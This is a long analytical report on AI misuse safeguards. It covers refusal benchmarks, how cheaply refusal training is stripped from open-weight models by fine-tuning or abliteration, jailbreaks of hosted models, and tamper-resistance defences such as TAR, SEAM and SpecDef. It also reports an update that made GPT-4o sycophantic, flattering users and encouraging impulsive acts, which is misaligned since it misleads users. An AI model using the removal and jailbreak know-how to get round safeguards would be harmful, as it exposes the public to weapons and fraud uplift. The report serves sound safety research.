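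Their argument works best for single requests. In a longer conversation, a user may reveal more than they intended. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ten chatbots with conversations about planned violence. Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* quotes one refusal that cited "the clear pattern of your questions". The user had asked about revenge on bullies, school stabbings, a map of one school and finally where to buy knives nearby. A shop that sells kitchen knives would readily answer the last question, but the chatbot could refuse because the conversation included the other three.

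Narayanan and Kapoor partly allow for this. They note that an account with hundreds of requests is much easier to judge than a single prompt, and that the provider of a hosted model can make that judgment about accounts. Cullen O'Keefe, who writes on AI and law, objected to their sweeping title in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024). He replied that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the system around it, and that blanket statements excluding either one don't help. He is right about the title, but their essay is less absolute, since it calls for training models to refuse certain requests.

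### Testing what a stated purpose changes

In July 2026 the London-based nonprofit Tech Against Terrorism announced the results of a pilot of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark in *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT*. The benchmark measures how models respond to requests for help with terrorism and violent extremism, and the pilot shows how much models rely on users' stated purposes.

The testers collected nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed. Each test consisted of one written prompt and one response, with no follow-up, no jailbreak and no second attempt after a refusal. The testers presented requests with three kinds of stated intent: an explicit wish to cause harm, no particular purpose, or a benign purpose such as research. They graded whether the model had complied and whether its response gave uplift, meaning help beyond what a person could get from other sources.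 For comparison, they used automated web searches to gather what a competent person could have found in a similar time.

The models refused fully in 57 per cent of cases. In another 15 per cent, they opened with a refusal or warning but then supplied the content. About a third of all responses gave usable uplift. When the testers changed the stated purpose from harm to research, but not the request's technical content, compliance rose from 17 to 42 per cent.

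Narayanan and Kapoor's argument explains much of that rise. A model can't check whether someone is a researcher, and some researchers need to ask about terrorism. Accepting every claim to be a researcher helps liars, but rejecting them all fails the people who study attacks in order to prevent them. A developer can train a model to give the claim less weight when the content is more dangerous, since instructions for a bomb are just as useful to a terrorist who says they are for research.

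Missing context does not explain the 17 per cent of cases in which the user stated a harmful purpose and the model helped anyway, or the responses that opened with a warning and then gave the content. Better refusal training could fix both failures without making the model any less useful to honest users.

Refusal rates also varied by topic. The models refused about 80 per cent of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons or acquiring firearms. Tech Against Terrorism concludes that developers have concentrated on the most recognisable threats. Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about lists of prohibitions applies here too.

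Developers' choices made a large difference. Anthropic's Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, with the Chinese model MiniMax close behind. Two models from Mistral came near the bottom. Two copies of open-weight models whose refusals someone had removed ranked as low or lower, complying with 89 and 100 per cent of requests. Among models with their safeguards intact, open weights did not explain the ranking. The Center for Countering Digital Hate found a similar spread among chatbots. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that Perplexity assisted in every response and Meta AI in 97 per cent, while Claude actively discouraged violence in 76 per cent. If missing context explained everything, models that received the same prompts would have done about equally badly.

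The pilot has several limits. All the prompts were in English, and they covered only 26 of the roughly 150 kinds of terrorist misuse that the organisation has identified. The nearly 2,500 responses were spread across 27 models, 26 kinds of misuse and three stated purposes. That is little more than one response per combination, so the overall percentages are more reliable than any claim about how one model handles one subject. The organisation also paid for the test, wrote the list of misuses and offers to help developers use that list in their own testing.

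Tech Against Terrorism describes its results as a conservative floor, because a real user could keep asking after a refusal. That is fair for a model running on someone's own computer. It is less certain for a hosted model, because the provider might notice the repeated attempts and close the account, which a test of single prompts can't measure. The pilot also did not test whether models refused harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would have ranked first, even though it would be useless to a historian of terrorism.

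### When the content is enough

The main objection to Narayanan and Kapoor is that some outputs are harmful whatever anyone does with them. Sexual images of children are the clearest case. Developers can train models to refuse all requests for them, regardless of who is asking or why, because no identity or purpose would make the images acceptable. They can also keep such images out of the training data. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this exception and add another, the reproduction of copyrighted text that a model has memorised. A developer can detect that by comparing the output with the original.

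They first listed sexual images made without the subject's consent as an exception too, then corrected themselves after a reader pointed out that consent isn't visible in the image. A model can avoid making these images only by refusing to make any intimate imagery. Many developers accept that restriction because the loss to people with a legitimate use is small compared with the harm. Hardly anyone would accept a similar ban on emails. A refusal can therefore make sense even when the content doesn't show whether a request is harmful, as long as it identifies a category of requests that the developer can refuse without too great a loss to legitimate users.

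A simple inequality describes the choice. Let *p* be the share of requests in a category that come from people who mean harm, *H* the average harm that refusing one of them prevents, and *B* the average benefit that an honest user loses through a refusal. Refusing the whole category does more good than harm when

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*B*.

If, hypothetically, one in 10,000 people who ask for a business email is a fraudster, refusing them all makes sense only if the harm prevented per fraudster is more than 9,999 times the benefit lost per honest user. For sexual images of children, no legitimate user loses anything, so refusal is always correct. Detailed questions about dangerous viruses are a harder case because nearly everyone who asks them may be a scientist, but a single successful attack could kill so many people that refusing the most dangerous questions is still worthwhile.

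*H* includes only harm that the refusal prevents. If the person can easily get the same help elsewhere, or can remove the refusal, *H* is close to zero and refusing mainly inconveniences honest users.

The table orders kinds of misuse by how much of the harm is visible in the content, from those a model can most easily recognise to those it can't recognise at all. This is more useful for deciding what to build into a model than grouping misuse by the tactics people used, as *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) did with about 200 reported incidents.

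| Kind of misuse | What the request or output reveals | What refusing the whole category would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of children | The harm itself, in any context | Nothing of legitimate value |
| Help with an attack that the user says they are planning | The purpose, because the user states it | Very little; some novelists and people making dark jokes |
| Sexual images of a real adult without consent | The sexual content, but not whether the person consented | Intimate images that the subject agreed to |
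| Detailed weapons questions with no stated purpose | A dangerous subject, but not the reason for asking | Some work by researchers and emergency planners |
| Routine laboratory questions that form part of a weapons project | Almost nothing, unless the model sees the other questions | Most help with biology |
| Accurate news summaries for a misleading campaign | Nothing; the propagandist adds the framing later | All help with summarising news |
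| A persuasive email for a fraudster | Nothing; the harm is in the attachment, the link or the account number | All help with business email |

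## What happens to each safeguard when the weights are published?

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can try to stop it from refusing harmful requests. Besides refusals, commercial services rely on filters, monitoring, account bans and repairs, most of which work only because the provider controls the computer running the model. The table compares what each safeguard does for a hosted model with what remains of it when someone runs an open-weight model on their own machine.

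| Safeguard | Hosted model | Open-weight model on the user's own machine |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The model declines many harmful requests, though users can sometimes talk it round | Works as released until someone changes the weights to remove it |
| Input and output filters | Block some harmful requests before the model sees them and some harmful replies before the user does | Optional; the user can leave them out |
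| Monitoring | The provider can spot a pattern across many requests | None; the developer receives no record of requests |
| Account bans | The provider can cut off a user it has caught | None; running the model doesn't require an account |
| Updates | Reach every user, including those who don't want them | Reach only people who choose to download the new version |
| Withdrawal | Ends everyone's access | Ends official downloads; existing copies keep working |

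People who want safeguards can still have them. A company that builds a customer service chatbot on an open-weight model has good reason to filter its replies, and may do it better than the original developer. *Public Safety*, part of a 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), gives the example of a therapy chatbot, whose maker can add filters for harmful mental health content that the developer of a general-purpose model might not think of.

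OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that some businesses will need to add their own safeguards to match the protections built into OpenAI's hosted services. OpenAI called the document a "model card" instead of its usual "system card" because other people would build the systems around these models.

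An inference provider that runs an open-weight model for customers can also filter requests and keep records. But a customer who dislikes this can run the same weights through another provider or on a rented machine.

### How much the layers add together

Companies combine safeguards because each one misses some harmful requests. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a hosted model has an input filter that misses 10 per cent of them, refusal training that misses 20 per cent and an output filter that misses 30 per cent. If the three layers fail independently, the share that gets past all of them is

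0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.006,

or 0.6 per cent. Of 10,000 harmful requests, 1,000 get past the input filter. The model answers 200 of those, and 60 of the answers get past the output filter.

Suppose someone downloads the same model and runs it without the filters. It now answers 2,000 of the 10,000 requests. If the user also cuts the model's refusals to 1 per cent of requests, it answers 9,900. Leaving out the filters takes no skill, and that step alone multiplies the number of harmful answers by 33.

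Real layers usually do worse than the multiplication suggests, because they tend to miss the same requests. The input filter, the model and the output filter all miss a fraudster's polite email about a supplier's new bank account, because it looks innocent. The layers can also share weaknesses, since many filters are language models trained on similar text. NTIA cites a jailbreak that researchers found for Meta's Llama 2 and that also worked on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, so a single jailbreak may well work on both a company's model and its filter. People who want to get past the layers also choose their wording for that purpose, so their requests are not a random sample.

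The correct calculation uses each layer's miss rate for the requests that got past the earlier layers. If the model answers half of the harmful requests that the input filter missed, and the output filter misses 80 per cent of those answers, then 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 4 per cent, of harmful requests get through. That is nearly seven times the first estimate, although the layers' overall miss rates can still be 10, 20 and 30 per cent. In the worst case, every request that gets past the input filter also gets past the other two layers, and 10 per cent get through.

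All these figures are for a single request. At 0.6 per cent per attempt, someone who could make 100 independent attempts would have a 45 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.994¹⁰⁰). A provider that notices the failed attempts can close the account well before the hundredth, but nobody monitors attempts on a private machine.

### Why OpenAI could withdraw GPT-4o but not gpt-oss-120b

In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o, a model OpenAI offered in ChatGPT, made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released the update over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had convinced it that something was wrong. Late that night it reduced much of the harm quickly by changing the system prompt,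 the standing instructions a provider gives a model before each conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version for everyone, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI had missed the problem before release. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the other tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. People who like a faulty model have little reason to replace it, but the rollback removed the update for them too.

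OpenAI has no such power over gpt-oss-120b. It acknowledges in the model card that determined attackers could fine-tune the model to bypass its refusals or optimise it for harm, and that OpenAI could then neither add protections nor revoke access. Casper and colleagues, who also contrast the two models, put downloads of gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face at more than 3 million a month. Many of these may be repeat downloads by the same organisations, but even a few thousand separate copies would be impossible to recall. The smaller gpt-oss-20b, at about 14 gigabytes, fits on a cheap memory stick.

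If OpenAI found a serious fault in gpt-oss-120b, it could publish a corrected version and ask hosting platforms to remove the old one. Many honest users would switch. Casper and colleagues accept that ending distribution can make a model much less accessible, but they know of no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they already have. If GPT-4o's weights had been public, most people running their own copy would probably have been glad to fix its sycophancy, but a fraudster would keep an old version if its fault helped with fraud.

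Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a hosted model, shows how a provider can respond to a possible route to misuse. Researchers at Amazon bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June 2026, three days after launch, the US government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everybody. It then trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, and restored access on 1 July.

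Anthropic maintains that the technique exposed only routine defensive work, which several weaker models could also do. If so, the danger was small. The episode is better evidence of how much control a provider keeps over a model it hosts, since nobody could have suspended or repaired published weights.

That control has drawbacks for honest users. Fable 5's customers lost access for nearly three weeks, and the new filter blocks more harmless coding requests than the old one did. In *Open weights, no brakes*, Vonk (2026) often recommends running models privately because nobody can then take them away, raise their price or quietly change them. He recognises that, for the same reason, nobody can recall a dangerous open-weight model.

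Developers can therefore change every copy of a model only before they publish its weights. In August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. It said it would use the time to test and strengthen its safeguards. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modified or used the model after release.

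### Why refusals are easy to remove

Refusal training makes a shallow change to a model's behaviour and leaves the underlying knowledge in the weights. Someone removing the refusals therefore only needs to make the model less likely to start its reply by declining, without teaching it anything about, say, poisons.

Removing a model's refusal training takes far less work than building a model. Training gpt-oss-120b took OpenAI 2.1 million hours of high-end processor time. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) reports undoing the refusal training of a model with 70 billion weights using one processor and less than $200. Removing refusals is also simpler than teaching them, because a model that answers everything doesn't need to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

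Several experiments suggest that refusal is closer to one general behaviour than to a separate rule for each subject. Lermen and colleagues included nothing about copyright in their additional training, yet the model also stopped refusing most requests to infringe copyright. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in the open-weight chat models they studied depended on a single "direction", a consistent pattern in the numbers a model computes while processing a request. According to Fafuła's summary in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026), suppressing this pattern removed refusals with little reported loss of ability.

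A small amount of further training can greatly weaken a model's habit of refusing harmful requests. *RefusalGuard* (2026), a paper that proposes a defence, tested several small models after further training on only ten harmful examples. In a Google model with two billion weights, refusals fell below 30 per cent and harmful requests succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time. The paper reports similar results for two larger models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

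Users can weaken a model's refusals by accident. Lermen and colleagues cite Qi and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning on harmless data can also damage a model's safety training. A hospital that fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own notes may therefore make the model less cautious without meaning to. The hospital needs to test the refusals again afterwards, because the developer's published results apply to the model before fine-tuning.

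Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026), in *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, tested the removal of refusal in 24 open models. They found that refusal was spread widely across a model's layers, especially in models with around a trillion weights, but wider distribution did not prevent removal. The type of safety training and the model's internal structure most reliably predicted how removal would affect the model, so developers have some influence over the result.

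### What removal costs

The most familiar figures, now dated, come from Lermen and colleagues' work on Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023 and which was then the most capable open-weight model. Before the additional training, the 70-billion-weight version refused 744 of 783 harmful questions, or 95 per cent. Afterwards it refused five, or 0.6 per cent. Lermen and colleagues kept the altered weights, the training data and the exact method private to avoid helping anyone misuse them.

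Removing safeguards has since become easier for people without specialist training. An interviewee in Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) says that it used to take a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory, and that anyone with internet access and a $400 laptop can now do it. That can only apply to small models, because such a laptop can't hold a trillion weights, but small models are enough for many purposes. Most people who want a model without safeguards don't have to make one, since Hugging Face lists more than 6,000.

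Standard methods can remove refusals from large models too. Hadetskyi and colleagues used them on Kimi K2, an earlier Moonshot model with one trillion weights, targeting only refusals about cybersecurity. All three work for Cracken AI, and they argue that refusals get in the way of authorised security work. Their commercial interest is a reason to read that argument with some care, but a company that tests its own network does have a legitimate use for a model that will discuss attacks.

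GLM-5.3 is a more recent case, and more worrying because the model is skilled at hacking. Vonk puts the cost of removing its safeguards at about $1,200, which is six times what Lermen and colleagues budgeted for Llama 2 but still a small expense for a criminal group. Neither figure includes the cost of running the model afterwards, which for the largest models can soon exceed the cost of removing their safeguards.

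Refusals are not consistently harder to remove from newer open-weight models than from older ones. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compares recent models with their predecessors by measuring how often each still refuses after an attempt to remove its refusals. With one group of techniques, the newer OLMo model, from the Allen Institute for AI, refused 37 percentage points more often than the older one, while the newer Mistral Small refused about one point less often than its predecessor. With a different technique, Google's newer Gemma refused 26 points less often than the older version, and Alibaba's newer Qwen refused 34 points more often.

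A developer who tests one technique for removing refusals before release, and finds that most refusals survive, has learned little, because someone who wants a model without refusals can try several techniques and needs only one to work.

### What else removal changes

Lermen and colleagues found no loss of general ability on two standard tests. The stripped 70-billion-weight model scored 63 per cent on exam questions from many subjects, against 62 for the original, and 83 per cent on a test of everyday reasoning, against 82. But such scores are weak evidence of how a model behaves when it has to make decisions.

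Fafuła tested this with stock predictions. He gave the same briefings on 60 companies listed on the Warsaw Stock Exchange to the original and stripped versions of a Gemma model and a Qwen model. Each week for 18 weeks, he asked them to predict whether each share would rise or fall, collecting 21,600 predictions in total. The original models never refused to make a prediction, so any difference between the versions was a side effect of removing refusals.

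The stripped Gemma predicted a rise 12 percentage points more often than the original, and the stripped Qwen 7 points more often. Both stripped models gave longer justifications and used fewer words that expressed uncertainty. Stated confidence fell slightly in Gemma but rose in Qwen, so the side effects of removal are hard to predict in an untested model. No version of either model showed any skill at predicting the market.

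Stripping reduced the quality of the answers less than it changed the models' attitude. All the models gave every answer in the required format. But Fafuła also asked what event would change their decisions, and the share of Gemma's answers naming a concrete price or level fell from 95 to 85 per cent after stripping. His study covers two mid-sized models, stripped by the same person, on one kind of decision, so other models may lose more or less quality.

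Such side effects should worry a business that wants a stripped model to act on its behalf. They are a weak deterrent to a fraudster, who can read each letter before sending it and ask for another. They matter more to someone who wants technical instructions and can't judge whether the answer is right. A refusal rate doesn't measure whether answers are correct, so the stripped models that complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests in the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark could still have given some instructions that would fail in practice.

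### Users talk hosted models past their refusals too

Supporters of open release can object that this comparison makes hosted models look safer than they are. People jailbreak hosted models too, and Anthropic concedes that making any model fully robust to jailbreaks is probably impossible. Some providers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model, and NTIA notes that technically skilled users can exploit this service to bypass safeguards.

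The objection is largely right about refusals, where the difference is one of degree. Lermen and colleagues found that a simple jailbreak reduced the unmodified Llama 2 models' refusals from nearly all harmful requests to between 35 and 55 per cent, while the stripped 70-billion-weight version refused none under the same jailbreak. Jailbreaking also takes some effort each time a trick fails or the provider blocks it. A stripped model keeps answering, and its owner can give copies to people who couldn't have stripped it themselves.

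The difference can still be large. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Anthropic's Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues published this analysis for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, so independent tests would be a better guide to the size of the gap. Some gap is to be expected, though, because Anthropic runs filters around its hosted models, while users can run GLM-5.3 without any.

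Better resistance to jailbreaks would close only part of the gap. CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI models, points out in its assessment of GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, that people who host an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, however robust. Resistance to jailbreaks still helps against casual users who won't tamper with the weights, or who use the model through a service that doesn't let them, but it does little to stop someone willing to download a copy with the safeguards removed.

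Hosted fine-tuning also leaves the provider with some control. NTIA explains that a provider can screen the data customers send and add training examples that reinforce safe behaviour. The provider can miss disguised examples, but anyone who fine-tunes published weights on their own hardware can skip both measures.

Once the weights are published, the developer can no longer monitor private copies or recall them. Someone who jailbreaks a hosted model sends the request through the provider's computers, so the provider can keep a record, discover the misuse later, close the account and repair the safeguard for every user, as Anthropic did within weeks of the report from Amazon. This doesn't catch everyone, because a criminal can spread requests over several accounts and a careless provider may not check its records. But the developer of an open-weight model has no records of private use to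 check. Outsiders may also find it hard to monitor what people do to published weights unless someone uploads the modified model, according to NTIA. The developer's only protection against a hostile user with a private copy is whatever it built into the weights before release.

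## Can a model be trained to resist having its safeguards removed?

Researchers have trained models that withstand some tampering, but nobody has yet shown that such a model can resist a determined person with a private copy. Ordinary refusal training isn't designed to resist tampering. A tamper-resistant model has to behave well both at release and after someone else has trained it on harmful examples.

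Researchers usually measure tamper resistance in steps, each of which is one update of the model's weights based on a small batch of examples. An ordinary open-weight model can stop refusing after a handful of steps.

### Self-destructing models

In *Self-Destructing Models* (2022), Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues argued that developers should plan for their weights to reach people who mean harm, and therefore wanted a last layer of defence inside the weights. Meta later gave its first Llama model only to applicants who agreed to its terms, but someone put the weights on a file-sharing network.

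"Self-Destructing Models" calls its goal "task blocking". People should be able to adapt the model to useful tasks as easily as before, but adapting it to a harmful task should take so much data, computing power and expertise that an attacker would do as well to start from scratch. The name "self-destructing" is a little misleading, because the model only becomes a poor starting point for the harmful task.

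The experiment was small and used an older type of language model that sorts text instead of writing it. The researchers tried to stop people from training the model to identify a person's gender while leaving it able to identify a person's profession. This largely worked, but only when they simulated the attacker's later training and prepared the model for it. Training the model to do badly at the harmful task did little to make an attacker's work harder.

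### TAR rehearses the attack

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, applied this idea to a modern chatbot, a version of Meta's Llama 3 with eight billion weights. Their method, Tampering Attack Resistance or TAR, works as follows:

1. The developer gives the model an ordinary safeguard, such as training that scrambles its internal response to text about a dangerous subject.
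2. The training program makes a temporary copy and tampers with it for 64 steps, as an attacker might.
3. It measures how much of the dangerous ability the copy has regained.
4. It adjusts the original model so that the same attack would achieve less.
5. In the same update, it corrects for any loss of usefulness on harmless text.
6. It discards the copy and starts again with another simulated attack, for 750 rounds in the main experiments.

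In symbols, TAR looks for the weights θ that minimise

λ₁ · E[*R*(*a*(θ))] + λ₂ · *U*(θ).

Here *a*(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack *a*, *R* penalizes the danger that remains in them, and E is the average over many simulated attacks. *U* penalizes lost usefulness. It adds the model's error in predicting harmless text to a measure of how far its internal calculations on that text have drifted during this training. λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two penalties. If λ₂ were zero, the developer could get excellent tamper resistance by replacing all the weights with random numbers, which would also make the model useless.

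In step 4, TAR calculates the correction that would make the tampered copy safer and applies it to the original model. This is a shortcut, because working out exactly how a change to the original would carry through 64 steps of tampering takes too much computation.

The choice of *R* made a large difference. Henderson and colleagues had tried to maximize the attacker's prediction error. When Tamirisa and colleagues did this, the error rose sharply in the first few steps of an attack and then fell as usual, so an attacker only had to keep going. For dangerous knowledge, they got better results by rewarding uncertainty in the tampered copy, so that it spread its probability evenly over many possible next tokens. With enough training, this held the attacker back throughout the simulated attack.

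They then attacked the finished models in up to 26 ways, mostly for 500 steps, and tested them with multiple-choice questions. The questions cover expert knowledge close to what a weapons project would need, rather than weapons instructions. Each has four options, so guessing gets about 25 per cent.

| Subject | Undefended model | TAR before tampering | TAR after tampering, average | General knowledge, undefended and TAR |
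|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3%, 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2%, 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2%, 60.7% |

With an earlier method of removing knowledge, the model's biosecurity score rose from 31 per cent to 65 per cent after the same attacks, so TAR was a real advance. But TAR lowered the model's general knowledge score by an average of 10.6 percentage points. The scores after tampering are also averages, so they don't show how well the most successful attacks worked. Tamirisa and colleagues report that TAR was less reliable against some attacks unlike those used in training, though they expected later work to fix this easily.

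TAR was much less effective at protecting refusals. After tampering, jailbreaks succeeded against the TAR model 64 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for the ordinary model. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10 before any tampering.

### SEAM makes harmful training damage the model

In *Self-Destructive Language Models*, Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025) object that TAR and similar defences only slow harmful training, so an attacker who trains harder still succeeds. Their method, SEAM, is meant to make harmful training ruin the model's other abilities.

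It relies on the gradient, a list with one number for each weight. Each number states how quickly the model's error would rise if that weight increased. Training lowers the error by moving the weights in the opposite direction to the gradient. Let *h* be the gradient for harmful examples and *b* the gradient for ordinary, harmless ones. An attacker who takes a small step of size η changes the weights by −η*h*. The error on harmless tasks then changes by roughly

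−η ‖*h*‖ ‖*b*‖ cos(*h*, *b*),

where ‖*h*‖ and ‖*b*‖ are the lengths of the two gradients. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. When it is negative, the whole expression is positive, so each step towards harmful answers also makes the model worse at ordinary work.

SEAM trains the model to make this cosine as low as possible. The full quantity that it minimises is

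*J* = *F* + α*P* + β*S*.

*S* is the cosine. *F* is low when the model is bad at predicting harmful answers, so an attacker has to take more steps and does more damage on the way. *P* is low when the model refuses harmful requests, and α and β set the balance. Wang and colleagues tested each part by leaving it out. Tampering barely affected the model's general ability without *S*, and the model did little better than guessing without *P*.

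SEAM was tested mainly on a version of Llama 2 with seven billion weights. Before any attack, the protected model averaged 50.8 per cent on four general tests, against 51.6 for the original, and people could fine-tune it for harmless tasks about as well as the original. Gentle tampering did not make it harmful. The most aggressive tampering reduced its general score to below 30 per cent, which is close to guessing on some of the tests.

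Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness score exceeds 10 per cent while its general score stays above 30. None of their main attacks met both conditions. In another experiment, they trained SEAM on seven categories of harm and attacked it with examples from seven others. After the mildest attack, the harmfulness score was 11.7 per cent and the general score 49.7, so this attack met their definition of a compromise. SEAM still helped, since the undefended model reached 27.1 per cent. But a developer can't foresee every category of harm, so the second experiment may be the more realistic test.

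The word "self-destructive" also suggests more deterrence than SEAM can provide, because someone who ruins a copy of a model can go back to the original download and try something else, as often as they like. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that future attackers may look for ways to add a harmful skill while protecting the model's general ability. They haven't tested SEAM on very large models.

### What happened when other people tested the defences

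*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) re-examined TAR and another defence, RepNoise, which is designed to turn a model's internal response to harmful requests into random noise. By then, TAR's developers claimed that it resisted up to 5,000 fine-tuning steps. Qi and colleagues used the models and code that the developers of each defence had released, and tested only the kinds of attack that each defence was meant to stop.

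Researchers repeated the original test of RepNoise five times, changing only the random order of the training examples. In two of the test conditions, the most successful of the five attempts made the defended model almost as harmful as one with no defence. The developers' published result was within the range of the five, so they had reported it accurately, but it was only one outcome of a process that varies. This was a weakness of both RepNoise and TAR, because an attacker can repeat the process and keep the best result.

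Other small changes produced very different results, including using a different program to carry out the same attack and slightly changing the format of the test questions. The effect of the format is particularly worrying because a model that fails a question in one format but answers it in another still has the knowledge in its weights. Qi and colleagues found that methods meant to remove knowledge often left it easy to recover.

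They recommend that developers make narrower claims, as makers of safes do. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, not that it is impossible to open.

Casper and colleagues found a similar gap between claims and tests across the field. Developers often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training steps or examples. In tests by other researchers, the best result Casper and colleagues know of is several hundred steps. Defences that last longer tend to remove much of the model's general knowledge and fluency. Even several thousand steps might take an attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

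In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show how much a defence's success can depend on the attack. They counted the training steps needed to bring a model up to 60 per cent on biosecurity questions, at five intensities of training. At the gentlest intensity, TAR lasted all 510 steps of the test. At the other four, it lasted between 66 and 126 steps, compared with between 10 and 30 for an undefended Llama model, so the attacker needed between three and seven times as many steps. RepNoise, which Rosati had helped to develop, lasted 40 steps or fewer at those four intensities. Data filtering, the method of *Deep Ignorance* (2025), keeps dangerous material out of the training data, and it lasted longest of the ten earlier defences against the most intense training.

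### TamperBench

These comparisons would be easier if everyone used the same test. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) introduces one and applies it to 21 open-weight models with up to eight billion weights, including five models with extra defences. Each model undergoes nine kinds of tampering. Two imitate the way fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally damage a model's refusals, six use harmful data, and one alters the model's internal calculations while it runs.

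For nearly every attack, the researchers used an automatic search to try 40 variations on each model, because success depends on details that an attacker can vary. A grading program scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. The researchers kept the most harmful version that had lost no more than a tenth of the original model's score on a difficult general exam. Without that limit, the search could produce models that agree to everything but are too damaged to give useful answers. In one case, the exam score fell from 59 to 18 per cent.

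Every model scored above 0.74 after the most effective attack. The undefended models with seven or eight billion weights scored between 0.86 and 0.90. Larger models were no safer in a smaller trial, where one with 32 billion weights scored 0.88 and one with 70 billion scored 0.93.

TAR did best among the defended versions of Llama 3, reducing the worst score from 0.88 to 0.76. But before any tampering, the TAR model got only about 18 per cent on the general exam, compared with 45 per cent for the original. Most of that drop came from wrong answers, though some came from answers in the wrong format. Few developers would publish a model that had lost more than half its score for so little protection. CRL, which trains a model to keep its internal responses to harmful and harmless requests far apart, preserved the exam score, but its worst score was 0.87.

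Hossain and colleagues also ran their own tests of seven defences on three models. Four defences left average harmfulness after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended level on two of the models. One of the four, SDD, is related to SEAM and is designed to make a model's answers worse as harmful training proceeds. Hossain and colleagues did not test SEAM itself, so its best results still come from its designers. Two other defences reduced the Llama models' exam scores to between 7 and 9 per cent, and the models still gave harmful answers after tampering.

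The defences did better against a much weaker attack that used few training steps and mostly harmless examples. A defence called Booster, adjusted for this attack, reduced the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 for a Qwen model, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 for a Llama model. Against a full-strength attack, every version in this experiment scored at least 0.82. CRL also gave some protection against accidental loss of safeguards, reducing the average score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26. That would be useful to a hospital that wants to train a model on its own notes without losing the model's refusals.

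TamperBench covers only defences meant to preserve refusals, so its results don't apply to models that never learned the dangerous material. For models that did learn it, *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) likewise reports that defences against fine-tuning are vulnerable to simple attacks.

### Mathematical limits

The failure of past defences in tests can't prove that every future defence will fail. Rosati and colleagues looked for a more general answer by studying what determines the speed of training.

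Training is like walking downhill in fog, where height stands for error. On a gently curving slope, the walker can take long strides. Where the ground curves sharply, a long stride overshoots the bottom, so the walker has to shuffle. Let *L* be the limit on how sharply the ground curves, and *D* the distance from the starting weights to the best ones for the task. If the ground is a smooth bowl, the best method that uses only gradients gets within ε of the lowest error in about

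√(2*LD*²/ε)

steps, and no method of that kind has a fundamentally better guarantee. Multiplying *L* by 10,000 therefore makes training about 100 times slower. Real models don't have such simple error surfaces, but greater curvature slows training on those too.

A pretrained model already has most of what it needs for a new task, so the distance *D* is short and a defender has to raise the curvature *L* instead. A model's weights are arranged in large grids called matrices, each of which has a largest "singular value", the most by which it can stretch the numbers passing through it. Rosati and colleagues prove that large singular values can force the curvature up. They also prove that a developer can inflate these values and compensate elsewhere, so that the model gives the same answers as before but becomes very hard to train.

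This defence is called SpecDef. In its developers' experiments with language models of up to 20 billion weights and an image generator, ordinary training broke down once the inflation was large enough. Scores on general tests changed by no more than one percentage point.

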